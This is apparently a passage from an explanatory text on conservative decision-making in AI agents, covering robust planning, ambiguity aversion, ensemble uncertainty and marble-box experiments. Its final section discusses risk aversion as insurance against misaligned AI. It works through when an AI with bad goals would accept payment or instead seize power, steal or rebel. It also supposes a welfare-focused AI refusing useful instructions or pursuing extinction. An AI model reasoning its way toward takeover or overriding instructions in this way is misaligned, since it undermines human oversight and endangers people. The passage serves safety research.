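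Suppose the first state is worth 10 and the second is worth nothing. The robust value of the action is then 6, so the agent would prefer a safe action worth 7. But some learning algorithms encourage exploration by planning for the best environment in the same kind of set. An agent using one of these would value the action at 8 and choose it over the safe one. Both agents model the same uncertainty, so the difference in caution comes entirely from the decision rule.

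The usual way of solving these problems can also exaggerate the danger, because it assumes that the opponent chooses separately for every state and action. This assumption is called rectangularity. Suppose a planner doesn't know whether a car has winter or summer tyres, and a route has a snowy stretch and a dry one. With winter tyres, the penalty is 1 on the snowy stretch and 3 on the dry one. With summer tyres, the penalties are reversed, so the total is 4 either way. A planner that assumes rectangularity combines summer tyres on the snow with winter tyres on the dry road, calculates a total of 6, and takes a detour with a penalty of 5.

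Rectangularity makes the problem quick to solve, provided the set also has a suitable shape. Designers can avoid the mismatch by listing complete environments, one for each type of tyre. But because the agent can't tell which environment it is in, it may need memory or random choices to do well, which makes good policies much harder to compute.

The sets in these examples are fixed in advance, but an agent could also learn which environments to take seriously. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) define an idealised agent that plans for the worst of the world models it still considers plausible. A single setting controls how many models count as plausible. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an unprecedented kind of event. The designers don't have to list the events they fear. If something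 has never happened, the agent's experience can't rule out a model in which it is disastrous, so the agent avoids it.

An agent this pessimistic would hardly explore, so it can hand control to a mentor, either a person or a policy that the designers know to be safe. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor while deferring less and less often. These results assume that the agent's models include the true environment and are varied enough to cover the disastrous possibilities. The agent is also a mathematical ideal that nobody could run on a realistic problem.

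### Teaching an agent what unfamiliarity feels like

Grau-Moya and colleagues altered the training experience of agents with memory so that they would no longer be neutral to risk and ambiguity.

To make an agent averse to risk, they rig the environment against it. Whenever several outcomes are possible, the training program makes those that the agent values highly less likely:

$$\rho(o\mid a)\ \propto\ T(o\mid a)\,e^{\beta V(o)}$$

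*T* is the true probability of outcome *o* after action *a*, *V* is the agent's own estimate of the outcome's value, and β is negative for a risk-averse agent. Suppose a box holds five green marbles worth +1 each and five red ones worth −1 each. With β = −0.1, the chance of drawing green in training falls from 50% to 45%, so the agent learns to value the box at −0.1 instead of 0. With β = −1, the chance falls to 12%. A box of identical marbles keeps its value because no outcome is worse than another. The agent therefore learns to avoid variable boxes while still maximising average reward under the altered training probabilities.

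In the tests, the agent chose between a box of ten white marbles, worth nothing, and a box with a random mixture of white, green and red. With β = −1, it chose the all-white box most of the time, and as β increased it took the mixed box more often. The same pattern appeared when the agent couldn't see into the boxes and had to learn their contents over 20 draws.

Ambiguity needed a different method because the agent has to detect that something is unfamiliar. The researchers first trained an ensemble of 20 agents on boxes of white, green and red marbles. All 20 learned nearly the same values for those colours, but their training did not determine how they would value any other colour. A second policy then learned to choose between the boxes. Its only inputs were the average and spread of the ensemble's value estimates for each box. Its training included blue marbles, which the ensemble had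 not been trained on.

Finally, the researchers introduced yellow marbles, which were new to both the ensemble and the second policy. The ensemble disagreed more as the number of yellow marbles rose. The agent avoided boxes with many yellow marbles if the blue marbles had been worth −1 in training, but sought out those boxes if the blue marbles had had a high reward.

The researchers repeated this in a small room with 20 marbles, including unfamiliar grey ones, and gave the agent 80 steps to collect them. Over 200 random layouts, an agent that had bad experiences with blue marbles picked up fewer grey ones than an agent that had good experiences with blue ones. It also picked up slightly fewer of the familiar green marbles that earned reward, because steering around the grey ones made the green ones harder to collect.

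This is unusually direct evidence on distributional uncertainty, because the agent became careful about something that none of its parts had seen. The second policy also learned its caution from ordinary reward. It could do so because the researchers let it observe the ensemble's disagreement and included unfamiliar things in its training, neither of which was true of the digit reader that was shown the boot.

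But the agent learned a single response to everything unfamiliar, and it learned that response from the blue marbles. If designers trained a self-driving car only on harmless surprises, it would learn to drive boldly into snow. Yellow marbles are also unfamiliar in exactly the same way as blue ones, so these experiments don't test how the agent would respond to a different kind of surprise.

### Would a suitable prior do the same?

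A Bayesian could reply that none of this is necessary, because an agent that doesn't know what the blue marbles are worth can assign a probability to each possible payoff and calculate the expected payoff. To make the agent avoid the blue marbles, the designers need only choose a prior in which unknown things are usually bad.

Grau-Moya and colleagues answer with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One box holds five red and five green marbles, and another holds ten marbles in an unknown mixture of red and green. Drawing a red marble wins a prize of 1. Someone who chooses the known box for its better odds must think the unknown box probably holds fewer than five red marbles. If green wins the prize instead, that person should prefer the unknown box, because fewer red marbles mean more green ones. Ellsberg argued that people would still choose the known box, and no single prior can explain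 both choices.

Modelling uncertainty with a set of priors can produce more caution. If the agent considers it possible that the unknown box holds anywhere from three to seven red marbles, and always plans for the worst case, it values the unknown box at 0.3 whichever colour wins and the known box at 0.5.

The example shows that aversion to ambiguity is more than a pessimistic prior, but it doesn't show that designers should want it. If the prize for the unknown box rises to 1.5, the agent values that box at 0.45 and still refuses it. Under a prior that treats red and green alike, the unknown box is worth 0.75 on average, so the agent gives up a third of the average reward it could have had. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that some economists consider such choices irrational, while others think it makes no sense to act confidently on an invented prior.

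The difference may be smaller in practice than it looks. The second policy in the marble experiments was trained on average reward, so its avoidance of yellow marbles is what we would expect from a Bayesian who had learned that unfamiliar marbles are usually bad. Also, as an agent learns more, its possible priors come to agree, so planning for the worst of them gives the same result as using one.

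### What explicit caution costs

The most serious drawback of planning for the worst case is lost exploration. In the two-lever example from the section on training in many environments, lever A always gives 0.5, while lever B gives 1 on either 80% or 20% of pulls, depending on the environment. Suppose an agent has 1,000 pulls and plans for the worst environment. There, each pull of B loses 0.3 on average compared with A, so the agent never tries B. If B is in fact the good lever, the agent gives up nearly 300 in reward to avoid a short test that would have lost very little even if B were bad.

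An agent that wrongly avoids a safe option will never correct its mistake, because it never tries the option again. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis likewise conclude from their experiments that risk-averse policies explore less. Such a policy needs a larger possible gain before it will try something new.

Designers also have to decide how averse the agent should be and what it should consider possible. Suppose the agent in Ellsberg's example must choose between the unknown box and a sure 0.35. If it thinks the box may hold between four and six winning marbles, its worst case is 0.4, so it chooses the box. If it allows for anything from two to eight, its worst case is 0.2, so it takes the sure payment. The agent has the same evidence in both cases and chooses differently only because the designers changed the range it considers possible.

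More risk aversion doesn't reliably produce more caution in practice either. On a small grid, the risk-averse and risk-neutral agents in Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's experiments behaved almost identically. On a financial task, the agent trained with CVaR and the one with the mildest risk-aversion setting, β = −0.001, were both overly cautious. Agents with settings of −0.01 and −0.1, which should have been more cautious, behaved much like an ordinary agent. This suggests that noise in training affected them more than the setting did. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis say that reducing the noise in their algorithm is essential before using it on harder problems.

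### When the ensemble agrees and is wrong

Most practical methods estimate ignorance from disagreement. If *K* networks predict the values *q*<sub>1</sub>, …, *q*<sub>K</sub> for an action, with average *q̄*, the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty is

$$u=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(q_k-\bar q)^2$$

If five networks predict that an action's value is 9, 7, 8, 10 and 6, the uncertainty estimate is 2. If they all predict 8, the estimate is 0, even if the true value is −50. The formula compares the predictions only with one another, so it can't detect an error they share.

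Charpentier and colleagues note that a finite ensemble isn't guaranteed to give meaningful uncertainty estimates on extreme inputs. The same is true of dropout, a method that takes less compute and works by switching off random parts of a single network and measuring how much its predictions change. Dropout's estimates also provably don't shrink towards zero as the agent gathers more data, so an agent that used them could stay cautious about a road it had driven a thousand times. Some common policy networks with no uncertainty estimate are worse, since they are provably overconfident on extreme inputs.

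The better experimental results depended on the models disagreeing enough with each other. The careful digit reader used 2,000 networks but still mostly guessed when a letter looked like a digit. The reward-model ensembles described earlier detected errors poorly when their members came from the same language model.

Training a model to state its uncertainty doesn't remove the problem. Damani and colleagues rewarded a language model for honest confidence, but it was much less well calibrated on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. If a designer used familiar questions to choose the confidence level below which the system should be cautious, that level would correspond to a quite different error rate on new questions. For example, if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time in testing but only 60% of the time after release, the system makes twice as many errors at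 that confidence level as the designer intended.

Conservative Q-learning penalises actions that are rare in its data instead of estimating uncertainty, so it also penalises safe actions that are missing from the data.

### Should AI systems be averse to risking their own money?

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes a different use for risk aversion, as insurance in case training gives a future AI system the wrong goals. If such a system were averse to risk in resources such as money and computing power, a small but reliable payment might persuade it to cooperate with people rather than try to seize power. The proposal addresses specification uncertainty by limiting the risks a system with bad goals would take, without requiring the system to doubt those goals.

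The recommended utility function for wealth *w*, in dollars, is

$$u(w)=1-e^{-\alpha w}$$

with α = 0.01 as the main example. Utility can never exceed 1, however rich the system becomes. Suppose it has a 50% chance of seizing nearly unlimited wealth and gets nothing if it fails, so trying is worth 0.5. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay *x* dollars, cooperation is better when

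$$0.51\,(1-e^{-0.01x})>0.5$$

This requires a payment of about $394. A risk-neutral system with the same beliefs would demand 98% of the most it could seize. With this utility function, the choice also doesn't depend on how much money the system already has.

Greater risk aversion can make a system less safe. Suppose the system can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With a risk-aversion coefficient (α) of 0.01, it cooperates. With α = 0.1, it steals, because stealing has an expected utility of 0.63 and cooperating has one of 0.51. Forethought also warns that a risk-averse system whose only goal was human welfare might refuse useful instructions that slightly raised the risk of a catastrophe. In an extreme case, it might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse outcome.

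One suggested training method would leave the reward unchanged and also pay the system real money. In a task with a single reward *r* between 0 and 1, the payment could be −ln(1 − *r*)/0.01 dollars. A reward of 0.5 would come with $69 and a reward of 0.9 with $230. Because the payment rises faster than the reward, a system that maximised expected reward would make the same choices as one that was risk-averse about money. The hope is that the system would learn this attitude to money and keep it after training.

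That hope depends on generalisation, because developers can offer only small gambles in training but the dangerous choice involves enormous stakes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small language model. Before training, the model chose a safe option labelled "Cooperate" 2% of the time when the stakes were astronomically high. After training on low-stakes gambles, that rate rose to about 70% with the best methods, including supervised finetuning, and to 52% with a method based on preferences between answers. Adjusting the model's internal activity instead raised it to 39%.

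This is a large change, given that the stakes differed by up to 98 orders of magnitude. But even the best models rejected the safe option about 30% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues say the effect is too inconsistent to be a reliable failsafe. The models also made these choices on a benchmark, and a capable agent may act differently when it has a real opportunity.

For some models, training on a description of a character may work better than training on gambles. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote a document describing an agent with this kind of utility function and trained four models to behave like it. The models did about as well on the benchmark as models trained directly on its type of question, which they had never seen in training. Two of the four did better than the directly trained models on unfamiliar tests. The choice of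 model and the amount of training text mattered most, so success with one model is weak evidence that the method will work with another.

One objection is that a risk-averse system might wait until it could seize power safely. Forethought accepts that payments won't restrain a system that is nearly certain to succeed, but expects less powerful systems to come first. People could then pay those systems to reveal bad goals and help make later ones safe. That is a reasonable answer if developers make good use of the time before more powerful systems arrive.

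A system could also misjudge its chance of success. With α = 0.01 and an $800 payment that it was certain it would receive, it would rebel only if it estimated that chance at above 99.97%. If it put the probability of being paid at only 98%, an estimate of 99% would be enough, even if that estimate was wrong. KataGo typically put its chance of winning at 99% or more for most of each game that it lost to its attacker.
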